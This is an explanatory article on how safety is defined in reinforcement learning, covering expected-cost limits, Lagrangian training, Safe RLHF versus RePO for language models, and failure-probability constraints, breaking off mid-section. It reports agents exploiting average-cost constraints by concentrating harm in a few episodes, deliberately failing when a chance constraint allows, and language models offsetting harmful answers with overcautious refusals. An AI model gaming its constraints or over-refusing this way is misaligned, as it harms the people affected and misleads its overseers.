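# Defining safety in reinforcement learning: limits on the probability of catastrophic failure and limits on expected cost

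## Policies, episodes, costs and failure states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts, receives a number that scores the result, called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher later. An agent that scores highly can still cause a good deal of damage along the way, which safe reinforcement learning tries to address. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as the learning of policies that maximise expected reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints also matters, during learning, deployment or both.

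This leaves open what a safety constraint is, and usage varies. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects five senses of the word "safe". One is the dictionary definition, "unlikely to cause danger or injury". Another counts an agent as safe if it never reaches a state that people have labelled unsafe. A third requires that the agent always be able to return to any state it has visited, so that its errors are reversible. An agent can meet some of these definitions and fail another. For example, a robot that drives into a corner and cannot get out may have hurt nobody and entered no state labelled unsafe, but it fails the test of reversibility. Comparing such definitions requires writing them mathematically, and nearly all of the mathematical versions use the same few terms.

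### The decision process

The basic model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). For a robot that fetches parcels in a warehouse, the state might include its position, speed and load, and the positions of people nearby. An action is a motor command, and the robot receives a reward of one point for each parcel delivered. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Anything in the robot's past that affects safety, such as brake wear from earlier use, must therefore be included in the current state.

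A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It may be random, in which case π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. During learning, the agent gradually replaces one policy with a better one. Safety requirements apply to policies, and the designer seeks the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet the requirement.

An episode is one run of a policy from a starting state to the end of the horizon H, the maximum number of steps. A trajectory is the record of the episode's states and actions. In the warehouse, an episode could be one shift. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tests safe-learning algorithms on simulated driving and running tasks, where an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

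Harm enters the model as a second signal, the cost c(s, a), which is zero or positive at every step. In Tetteh and Fleming's running tasks the cost is 1 on each step at which the simulated animal or robot exceeds a speed limit, and 0 otherwise. The episode cost is the total,

C = Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ).

Harm needs a separate signal because subtracting a penalty from the reward fixes an exchange rate between parcels and accidents. An algorithm that maximises the combined score will accept accidents whenever enough parcels come with them. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that the weights need tuning and that no choice of weights guarantees in advance that the agent will respect a limit. With a separate cost, the designer can state the limit directly. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent maximises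 reward while keeping one or more expected costs within a budget d.

Many algorithms also use a discount factor γ, a number at most 1, and multiply the reward or cost at step t by γᵗ. Discounting keeps sums finite over an endless horizon and makes learning more stable, but it also shrinks the cost of late accidents. With γ = 0.99, an accident of cost 100 at step 500 adds about 0.66 to the discounted total, so a policy whose accidents come late in the episode looks almost harmless. Tetteh and Fleming's implementations train on discounted quantities and then evaluate the finished policies on undiscounted ones, so the "cost" an algorithm controls can differ from the "cost" an evaluator reports.

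Some harms are not easily added up. For these, the designer defines a failure set F of states that count as catastrophic, such as a crashed helicopter, a bankrupt fund or a robot that has fallen down a stairwell. Each trajectory either enters F or does not.

### Why a policy has a distribution of costs

Two episodes run with the same policy will usually have different costs. The starting state varies, the policy itself may choose actions at random, and the environment is partly random, as when a wheel slips or a person steps out of an aisle. The episode cost C is therefore a random quantity, and each policy has a distribution of C, which gives the possible totals and the probability of each.

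Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the budget of 25 that they use in all their tasks, even though one episode in ten costs four times the budget. A second policy that cost exactly 10 in every episode would have the same mean, but people standing next to the machine would probably not consider the two equally safe.

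A definition of safety is in effect a rule that classifies such a distribution as acceptable or unacceptable. These rules differ in four ways.

### Four choices in any definition of safety

The designer must first decide whether to measure a sum of costs or the occurrence of an event. In a sum, small harms accumulate and can outweigh a large one. An event is recorded only when the agent first enters F, so near misses and later entries in the same episode don't count. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives both versions for the same set of unsafe states. One limits the expected number of steps the agent spends there, and the other limits the probability that it ever enters. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a similar pair and notes that, with a suitable choice of cost, a limit on the sum can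 imply a limit on the probability, although the two are not equivalent. Both versions require judgements that mathematics cannot settle. Using a sum means assigning a number to every harm, and so deciding how many scratches are as bad as a broken leg, while using an event means drawing a boundary and accepting that everything just outside it counts as safe.

The distribution is then summarized by a single number, which may be the mean, the probability of a bad outcome, the average over the worst fraction of episodes, or the maximum. The choice of summary can reverse the ranking of policies even in tiny problems. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, objected to the mean as a criterion, and García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's with two policies and three states. Leaving aside a small term common to both, the first policy earns 311 on average and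 44 at worst, while the second earns 310 on average and 310 at worst. The first is therefore better by 1 on average, but the second is better by 266 in the worst case. Similarly, for costs, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) points out that a policy with a small expected cost may still produce unsafe trajectories with a probability that is far from negligible. In Tetteh and Fleming's case of 90 zero-cost episodes and 10 high-cost ones, the worst tenth has an average cost of 100, ten times the mean.

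Some researchers limit the variance of the reward. García and Fernández point out that variance penalises unusually good outcomes as heavily as unusually bad ones. It can also understate risk when the worst outcomes are severe but very rare, which is what most people mean by a catastrophe.

A definition must also specify the period over which a limit applies. Some limits apply at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues cite the torque of a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can permanently damage the hardware, and the dose of a drug or radiation at each treatment. Other limits apply to a whole episode, as a budget does, or to the agent's lifetime. The choice of period matters a great deal for rare events, because a risk that seems tolerable for one shift may be intolerable over ten years.

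The period a limit covers also depends on whether it applies while the agent is still learning or only once it has finished. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a cleaning robot that sensibly experiments with ways of mopping but then puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. A limit on the finished policy would not forbid this, since that policy may have learned to avoid outlets. García and Fernández argue that an agent with no outside knowledge must visit a dangerous state before it can recognise the state as dangerous, so avoiding all harm during learning requires a teacher, demonstrations or some other source of prior knowledge. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by whether their safety guarantee covers training or begins only after the policy has converged. They treat learning from a fixed set of old data as a special case, because an agent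 that does not touch the real environment while it learns can do no damage there during that time, though it may do so afterwards.

Finally, a definition of safety has to specify how to treat ignorance of the environment. García and Fernández separate inherent uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of the world, from parameter uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the probabilities. If a warehouse robot skids on one in 10,000 passes over a ramp, the uncertainty about which pass it will be is inherent, and no amount of study will remove it. But engineers who have watched only 200 passes without a skid cannot rule out a rate of one in 100. This is parameter uncertainty, and it shrinks as they collect more data. One way to handle it is to consider all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data and judge each policy by the worst case among them. Another is to accept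 a small chance that the algorithm draws a wrong conclusion from the data.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the expected cost of every policy that the algorithm runs during learning, and its theorem holds with high probability over the randomness of learning. Because the limit is on expected cost, any single episode may exceed the budget even when the theorem holds. The learning error β is the probability, over the data, that an algorithm's safety theorem fails for the policy it returns, whereas the risk tolerance δ is the largest probability of failure that a constraint allows the policy itself. A theorem about mean cost with β = 0.01 therefore does not imply that 99% of episodes will be safe.

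### A robot with three policies

A warehouse robot illustrates the effect of these choices. It incurs a cost of 1 each time it bumps into something and a cost of 100 if it falls down a stairwell. The failure set F contains the states in which the robot has fallen. A fall ends the episode, so each episode has at most one fall. Costs are undiscounted, and the three policies being compared deliver the same number of parcels, so reward does not affect the comparison.

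| Policy | What happens in an episode | Episode cost C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 bumps, no fall | 20 | 1 |
| B | no bumps, no fall | 0 | 0.99 |
| B | no bumps, one fall | 100 | 0.01 |
| C | 5 bumps, no fall | 5 | 0.999 |
| C | 5 bumps, one fall | 105 | 0.001 |

(The letter C on its own always means the episode cost; the third policy is always "policy C".)

Each of the three policies is the safest under at least one definition that researchers use. The owner of the shelves has reason to prefer policy B, because policy A causes twenty dents a shift, while 99 in 100 shifts under policy B pass without damage. Someone who works at the foot of the stairs will worry more about falls and prefer policy A. Policy C bumps a quarter as often as policy A and falls a tenth as often as policy B, which some will consider a sensible compromise and others a bad combination of both faults.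 More testing would not settle the dispute, which is about the definition of safety, because the table already gives the complete distribution for each policy.

### A short history of the definitions

Heger's 1994 paper warned that deciding by expected value can be "treacherous" and proposed Q̂-learning, an algorithm that minimises the worst-case discounted cost instead. Mihatsch and Neuneier, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), judged the worst-case criterion typically too restrictive. Most later research adopted the framework of constrained Markov decision processes from Eitan Altman's 1999 work. Kushwaha and colleagues credit that work with showing that a finite problem of this type has an optimal policy that does not change over time, though it may have to randomise. In 2015, García and Fernández separated methods that change what the agent optimises from methods that change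 how it explores, and divided the first group into worst-case, risk-sensitive, constrained and other criteria. The constrained group has since grown, and in 2024 Wachi and colleagues found seven formulations within it. Four of these limit the expected total cost, the expected time in unsafe states, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and the expected cost at each step. The other three require the agent to stay within its limit with probability 1. One applies the limit over the whole episode, and the other two apply it at every step, one with a fixed threshold and one with a threshold that varies over time. The limit on expected total cost remains among the most popular, largely because it has the same mathematical form as the reward that these algorithms already maximise.

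## Safety as a limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process turns the limit on expected total cost into an optimisation problem. Writing R for the total reward of an episode, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Both averages run over the starting state and the randomness in the policy and the environment. If there are several kinds of harm, the designer gives each its own cost and budget. A policy that stays within every budget is feasible, and much of the literature calls it safe, as Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) do in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

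*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for research on safe exploration, and introduced a set of simulated tasks called Safety Gym. The paper's stated motive is stricter than the formalism. It says that certain errors are unacceptable and that robots working with people should never injure them while exploring. A limit d on average cost guarantees this only when d = 0, because costs cannot be negative and an average of zero therefore rules out any costly episode. Any larger limit permits some harm, and the limits used in practice are nearly always larger. The average is popular more for its mathematical properties than for how well it fits the paper's motive.

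### Why the average is convenient

Reward and cost are both sums over steps. The expected cost from state s onwards, V_c(s), therefore satisfies the same recursion as expected reward:

V_c(s) = E[c(s, a) + γV_c(s′)].

A network that learns to predict future reward can learn to predict future cost if it is trained on costs instead of rewards. The policy gradient, a formula for adjusting the probabilities of actions to raise an expected sum, also applies to cost unchanged. Because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, an agent trained on the single reward r − λc maximises E[R] − λE[C], provided that reward and cost have the same discount factor. Most other summaries of the distribution of C do not add in this way. For instance, the 95th percentile of a sum need not equal the sum of the 95th percentiles.

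Linear programming finds the best feasible policy exactly for a small problem with known transition probabilities. Chow and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to extend this method to unknown environments or very large state spaces. The Lagrangian method is the usual choice in those settings.

### The Lagrangian method

The method replaces the constraint with a price. For a number λ ≥ 0, called the multiplier, define

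L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d).

The objective falls by λ for each unit by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, and rises by λ for each unit by which it is below the limit. The algorithm then alternates between two steps.

1. Policy update: hold λ fixed and train the policy on the reward r − λc with any standard algorithm.
2. Multiplier update: run the new policy, measure its average cost Ĉ, and replace λ with max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where η is a small step size.

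The multiplier λ rises while the policy's expected cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The algorithm therefore searches automatically for how much weight to give cost relative to reward. Training a policy to completion for every value of λ would be very slow, so practical versions alternate between a few policy updates and one small update to λ.

Suppose the warehouse robot can drive either fast or slowly for a shift. Fast driving delivers 10 parcels at a cost of 100, slow driving delivers 4 parcels at no cost, and the limit on expected cost is 25. Leaving out the term λd, which is the same for both, fast driving scores 10 − 100λ and slow driving scores 4, so slow driving scores higher once λ exceeds 0.06. With η = 0.001, the method proceeds as follows.

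| Round | λ | Better policy at that price | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 100 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.075 | slow | 0 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.050 | fast | 100 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.125 | slow | 0 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.100 | slow | 0 | 0.075 |
| 6 | 0.075 | slow | 0 | 0.050 |

Round 7 repeats round 3, and from there the robot drives fast in one round out of four. Its average cost is 25, and it delivers 5.5 parcels on average. No mixture of the two ways of driving delivers more parcels on average within the budget, because driving fast in a fraction p of shifts has an average cost of 100p, so p can be at most a quarter.

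### Zero duality gap

For any λ ≥ 0, the highest value of L is at least the best feasible reward, because a feasible policy has E[C] ≤ d and the penalty term λ(d − E[C]) therefore can't lower its score. Each λ thus gives an upper bound on the best feasible reward. The duality gap is the lowest of these bounds minus that reward, and when it is zero, the penalty is as good as the constraint. In the warehouse example, the lowest bound occurs at λ = 0.06, where fast driving scores 10 − 0.06 × 75 = 5.5 and slow driving scores 4 + 0.06 × 25 = 5.5. The best mixture of the two also earns 5.5, so the gap is zero. If the robot had to drive the same way in every shift, the best feasible reward would be 4 parcels and the gap would be 1.5.

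Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero for discounted problems in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its budget (Slater's condition). The policy may be any randomized rule for choosing actions. The result is not obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy and nonconvex problems usually have a gap.

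Their proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that the agent spends in each state-action pair. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in this measure. The set of attainable measures is convex, so any weighted average of two policies' measures is the measure of some third policy, whose expected reward and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. The best attainable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, and concavity together with Slater's condition makes the duality gap zero.

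For neural network policies, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by a quantity proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the network's error in imitating an arbitrary policy. At γ = 0.99, this multiplies the error by 100. They acknowledge that commonly used networks output only the mean of an action distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they are not generally flexible enough for the theorem to apply. The policy step must also come close to maximising L, which no deep learning algorithm guarantees.

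A zero gap also does not guarantee that training with the best λ returns a feasible policy. At λ = 0.06 fast and slow driving score the same, so an algorithm may return fast driving, whose expected cost is four times the budget. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that methods of this type do not in general converge to an optimal policy. In the paper's example, an agent has to spend a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible of the rest in a third place between them. Choosing between the available moves at random solves the problem, but no fixed set of multipliers makes that policy score higher than all others. The paper proposes making λ an input to the policy and continuing to update it after deployment. The average over the agent's whole life then meets the requirement with probability 1, though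 this guarantee does not apply to any single episode, and the reward comes within a small distance, proportional to η, of the optimum. In the warehouse, the robot would keep cycling between fast and slow driving, with a cost of 100 in every fourth shift.

Chow and colleagues add that the iteration is prone to numerical instability and that its policy is safe only asymptotically, with little assurance about the policies it runs before then. The more recent *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) tries to steady the multiplier λ with a feedback controller that responds to the size, accumulation and rate of change of the excess cost, and that stops accumulating when λ reaches its ceiling. Constrained Policy Optimization, another well-known algorithm, instead bounds how far each update can take the policy over the cost limit.

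### A budget of 25 in 1,000 steps

Most experiments in this field use the same cost budget as Tetteh and Fleming, 25 over 1,000 steps. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, applies it to six running tasks and four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost.

An average of 25 violations per episode is 2.5% of the 1,000 steps. A policy meets this limit if it commits 25 violations in every episode, or if it spends all 1,000 steps of one episode in 40 in violation and commits none in the other 39. In the robot example, a fall has a cost of 100, so a robot that fell down the stairs in one shift out of four and never bumped into anything would just meet the limit.

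A limit of zero can prevent learning. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that with this limit, on a simulated hand and several running tasks, failures were very rare but the policies were too conservative to learn anything about the task, so its experiments use a limit of 0.1 on those tasks. Even the usual limits can be hard to meet on some tasks. In the results that accompany *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), unconstrained training produces a cost about six times the limit on a task in which a simple robot must press buttons. Seven of the eight other algorithms also exceed the limit, and the one that complies earns practically no reward. On a running task where unconstrained training produces a cost nearly 37 times the limit, seven of the same eight comply and the eighth exceeds the limit by 1%.

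Because the pass mark applies to a mean, a small difference can determine whether an algorithm passes. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two algorithms on a navigation task after 3 million training steps. One has an average cost of 30.3 and fails, while the other has an average of 23.3 and passes. The uncertainty on each average is more than 11, and the two algorithms' rewards are nearly equal. The averages also don't show how the cost is spread over episodes. Tetteh and Fleming's measurements of the worst episodes, discussed in a later section, show that the spread can be wide.

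Applied to the three warehouse policies of the previous section, the definition gives

- policy A: 20
- policy B: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1
- policy C: 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 105 = 5.1.

All three policies have an expected cost well below the budget of 25. By this measure, policy B looks much safer than the other two, even though it sends the robot down the stairs ten times as often as policy C.

### The objection from compensation

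Critics question the safety of a limit on expected cost because the constraint depends on the distribution of C only through its mean, so an episode that costs less than d can offset another that costs more. Hou and colleagues give the general case, in which a policy with no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of L in the rest is feasible whenever 0.05L ≤ d. At the benchmark budget of d = 25, L can be as high as 500, twenty times the limit.

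Beyond the algebra, the argument assumes that a quiet shift does nothing for the person hurt in a bad one. If that is right, a policy can satisfy the constraint even when nobody would accept its bad episodes, because its good episodes lower the expected cost despite being irrelevant to the bad ones.

The earlier example of fast and slow driving suggests that training may well produce such policies. The best policy that met the budget on average incurred four times the budgeted cost in a quarter of all shifts, because using the full budget let it deliver more parcels. An agent that maximises reward under an average limit has a reason to reduce cost where this loses little reward and accept higher cost where it gains more reward, and the constraint does not discourage it from concentrating the cost in a few episodes.

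Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that expected cost ignores how costs accrue within an episode and so treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. They propose measuring the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, which is the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, averaged over episodes. A robot that brushes a wall 25 separate times and one that pins somebody against the wall for 25 steps have the same episode cost, but the first scores 1 on this measure and the second scores 25.

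The measure distinguishes brief lapses from prolonged ones, which is useful when danger grows with exposure, as with overheating. It is less suited to sudden catastrophes, because a fall that is over in one step counts as a run of length 1, the same as a brush against the wall. The measure is still an average over episodes, so short runs in most episodes can offset a very long run in another.

### Where the average is the right quantity

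Unlike injuries to people, some harms add up across episodes, so that a saving in one episode makes up for an excess in another. A motor bearing wears out after a certain total load, regardless of which shift supplied it, and an operator pays for the total energy used. Over many episodes, the total cost comes close to the number of episodes times E[C]. Over 1,000 shifts, the total is about 20,000 for policy A and about 1,000 for policy B. If the cost is money for repairs and the stairwell is empty, the owner should prefer policy B, and a limit that weighted its ten or so falls heavily would be a mistake.

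A limit on expected cost also suits frequent small harms. If a robot dents a shelf a few times a day, the owner has to budget for the average number of dents, and a limit on the worst shift would be of little use. The average is also easy to measure because every episode provides data on it.

Defenders of the average can also answer that policy B looks safest only because the cost assigned to a fall is too low. If a fall costs K instead of 100, the expected cost is still 20 for policy A, but 0.01K for policy B and 5 + 0.001K for policy C. Policy B then has the lowest expected cost when K is below about 556, policy C when K is between about 556 and 15,000, and policy A when K is above 15,000. The definition can therefore favour any of the three, depending on how many bumps the designer considers as bad as one fall.

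This is a fair reply, but it shifts the difficulty to choosing K. A designer may be sure that falls are very bad but unsure whether they are 500 or 20,000 times as bad as a bump, and the two ends of that range give different answers. The benchmarks' default doesn't help, because it assigns every unsafe step a cost of 1.

### An average over a language model's answers

The same dispute has arisen over language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates feedback on helpfulness from feedback on harm. A reward model learns which answers people find helpful, and a cost model learns which they find harmful, partly from labels that cover 14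 categories of harm. In decision-process terms, the prompt is the starting state and the finished answer is an episode. The cost is positive for a harmful answer and negative for a harmless one, whereas the costs used so far were non-negative.

Dai and colleagues start from the requirement that every answer to every prompt have a cost of at most zero. Because they judge this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they instead limit the average cost over prompts and answers, with an adjustable margin, and apply the Lagrangian method. After three rounds of training, which included a search for prompts that still drew harmful answers, human labellers judged 2.45% of answers to the test prompts harmful, down from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B. Adjusting the multiplier during training also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed penalties between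 0.01 and 100.

But signed costs make compensation easier. Non-negative costs can't fall below zero, whereas a very harmless answer can have a negative signed cost that offsets the cost of a harmful one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation" and illustrates it with two prompts. If the answers have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the model satisfies the limit, although half of its answers are harmful. An overcautious refusal of one request can therefore offset a dangerous reply to another.

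They also observed this during training. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and further training under the average limit did not make it safer. Dai and colleagues had noticed related behaviour in their third round, where training tended to hold harmlessness at its current level once the model was safe enough. Dai and colleagues consider this an advantage because it avoids making the model needlessly cautious, but whether it is one depends on how many of the model's answers are still unsafe at that point.

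Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), an alternative from Peng and colleagues, restores the requirement on every prompt and answer. It replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so harmless answers count as zero and can't offset harmful ones. The average of max(C, 0) is zero only if the model gives no harmful answers. In each training batch, the algorithm separates the safe answers from the unsafe ones. It trains the model to maximize helpfulness on the safe answers and helpfulness minus λ times harm on the unsafe ones. The weight λ rises, up to a ceiling, as long as any unsafe answers occur, and it never falls.

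Peng and colleagues compared the two approaches on two small models. A cost model scored one set of test answers and GPT-4 judged another, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
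| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Under Safe RLHF, the smaller model's safe answers offset its unsafe ones: its average cost is well below zero, yet the cost model classifies 23% of its answers as unsafe. Some of RePO's advantage may come from stronger pressure towards safety, since its average cost is also lower. On Alpaca-7B, however, the two methods have similar average costs, and RePO still cuts the unsafe share from 9.4% to 3.9%. Helpfulness rose slightly on both models under RePO and fell under Safe RLHF.

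RePO does not meet its own requirement that no answer be unsafe. Part of the theory that makes a limit on average cost attractive also no longer applies. Since max(C, 0) is never negative, no policy can keep its average strictly below zero, so Slater's condition fails. Peng and colleagues therefore describe λ as a growing penalty rather than a Lagrange multiplier.

Other papers change the constraint in different ways. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and tracks the remaining safety budget as the model writes each answer, so that the limit applies to each answer. Safe RLHF also doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model satisfies even the average limit, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a bound on the probability that the model violates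 it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the formulation of Dai and colleagues, which limits the average, as the standard objective for constrained RLHF.

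## Safety as a limit on the probability of entering a failure state

A designer who does not want low-cost episodes to offset disastrous ones can limit the probability of disaster instead of the expected cost. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001) takes this approach for decision processes with a finite number of states, some of them "fatal". It defines the risk of a policy as the probability that an agent following the policy enters a fatal state. The designer looks for the policy with the highest value among those whose risk stays below a chosen threshold.

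Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, developed the idea and tested it. With F for the failure set and δ for the threshold, the risk of policy π from starting state s is

ρ(π, s) = P(sₜ ∈ F for some t | s₀ = s),

and the agent maximises expected reward subject to ρ(π, s) ≤ δ for every starting state that matters to the designer. Entering F ends the episode, which can also end harmlessly, for example at a goal. Because the limit applies to each starting state separately, a low risk from one cannot offset a high risk from another.

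Geibel and Wysotzki's motivating example is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure rises too high. The reward is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to include in it a penalty for an explosion that could kill people. A limit on the probability of an explosion requires no such penalty. In the warehouse example, the designer no longer has to decide how many bumps are as bad as a fall.

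### A grid world and a feed tank

Many earlier methods for cautious learning reduce the variance of the reward or improve its worst values. García and Fernández list the probability of visiting error states as a separate criterion, and two experiments by Geibel and Wysotzki show why it is separate.

The first is a grid of 6 × 6 cells, in which the 11 cells along the left and bottom edges are failure states. One goal is in the top-right corner, far from these edges, and the other is next to them. The agent earns 1 for reaching either goal, discounted at γ = 0.9, so it earns more by arriving sooner. With probability 0.21, a move takes the agent in one of the three other directions instead. The risk must stay below 0.13 starting from any of the 25 remaining cells.

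The lowest-risk policy meets this limit from every cell and has an average value of 0.442, but from some cells near the dangerous goal it sends the agent to the distant one. The highest-value policy reaches 0.46, about 4% more, but its risk exceeds 0.13 from two cells beside the edges. To find a policy between these two, the algorithm scores policies by ξ × value − risk and raises the weight ξ from zero until the risk from some cell crosses the limit. It stopped at ξ = 0.64, with a policy that uses the nearby goal more often than the lowest-risk policy does and stays below the limit from all 25 cells.

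A worst-case criterion could not have ranked these policies, because they all have the same worst outcome. Variance would not have helped either. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that reaches the failure states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that goes straight to the goals.

In the second experiment, a tank feeds a distillation column. Liquid flows in at random rates over 16 steps, and the controller sets the outflow, which should stay as close as possible to 0.8. The reward is minus the squared deviation from that value. The plant fails if the tank level, which starts at 0.4, leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75.

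A constant outflow of 0.8 earns the best possible reward in every run, with no variance. But at the average inflow, it lets the level rise to 0.74 by the fourth step, and the spread of the inflows implies that the level is already above the limit at that step in about 30% of runs. The reward does not reflect this because it depends only on the outflow. Geibel and Wysotzki also tried an earlier risk-sensitive algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch on the tank, and changing its risk setting did not change the result.

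They compared their method with a mathematical programming approach by Li and colleagues, which assumes a linear system and normally distributed inflows and fixes the schedule of outflows in advance. One version of the learned controller also follows a fixed schedule, while the other observes the level in the tank. The figures are squared deviations from the ideal outflow, so lower is better. Those for the learned controllers are averages over ten training runs.

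| Controller | Failure probability at most 0.2 | Failure probability at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, observes the level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

Halving the tolerated risk multiplies the deviation by about 4 for Li and colleagues' schedule, about 6 for the learned schedule, and less than 3 for the controller that observes the level. How much a given δ reduces performance therefore depends a good deal on what the agent can observe.

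In a harder version of the problem, the concentrations of two substances must also stay within limits. The learned controller's lowest risk was 0.062, so it would not have met a risk limit of 0.05. Geibel and Wysotzki suspect that more information about the inflows or the past would lower this risk.

### The current definition

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if

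P(sₜ ∉ F for all t = 0, …, H) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is a chance constraint, which requires an event to have at least a stated probability. It is joint because one probability covers all time steps. The policy's failure probability, which is one minus the left-hand side, may be at most δ. Geibel and Wysotzki's limit applied to each starting state separately, whereas this one applies to the average over starting states, so the failure probability may exceed δ from some starting states if it is low enough from others.

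Chen and colleagues object that a limit on expected cost can allow violations in every episode, even though a single collision is unacceptable in driving. They would prefer to guarantee safety on every possible trajectory, but they consider that ambitious and settle for safety with high probability. The training method in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* also accepts limits of this form. Policies trained with it have controlled a humanoid robot and flown a small drone between waypoints without collisions.

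For the warehouse robot, the failure probabilities per episode are

- policy A: 0
- policy B: 0.01
- policy C: 0.001.

By probability of failure, policy A is the safest and policy B the least safe, which reverses the order by expected cost. A tolerance of δ = 0.005 admits policies A and C and excludes policy B. Neither the cost of a fall nor the twenty bumps in each of policy A's shifts affects the ranking.

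### Failing on purpose

A tolerance of δ allows failure in a fraction δ of episodes, and an agent may have reason to fail that often. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a one-step problem. The agent can do nothing, which costs nothing and always fails, or make an attempt, which costs 1 and succeeds half the time. It must succeed with a probability of at least 0.25 and should otherwise keep its average cost low.

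An agent that always makes the attempt succeeds half the time at a cost of 1. The optimal policy instead tosses a fair coin and makes the attempt only on heads, so it succeeds with probability exactly 0.25 at an average cost of 0.5. It deliberately fails in half of the episodes because doing so incurs little cost and the constraint allows it.

Schmid and colleagues think it is reasonable to count the savings from failed trajectories when failure is reversible. If an office warms to 26 °C on a summer day instead of the intended 23 °C, the operator saves energy and can cool it again later. Counting these savings makes no sense for an airline, because nobody benefits from the fuel that a crashed aircraft did not burn. They therefore minimise only the cost of the trajectories that stay safe. Under this objective, always making the attempt is optimal in the one-step problem.

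They also simulated a delivery robot that must reach its target safely with a probability of at least 0.6. Under the usual objective, the robot sometimes abandons the delivery to save energy and otherwise takes a long, safe route. Its successful deliveries had an average cost of 21.8 over 1,000 simulated runs. Under the changed objective, the average cost was 19.7, at the risk of some high-cost failures.

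Whether this incentive exists depends on the reward the agent receives after it fails. In the grid world, an agent that failed lost its chance of reaching a goal, so it had some reason to avoid failure even without a constraint. In the feed tank problem, the controller was penalized for every deviation from the ideal outflow until the first violation but not afterward, so failing early could spare it later penalties.

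### The period

The figure of 0.001 for policy C is for one shift. If shifts are independent and each has probability p of a fall, the probability of at least one fall in n shifts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

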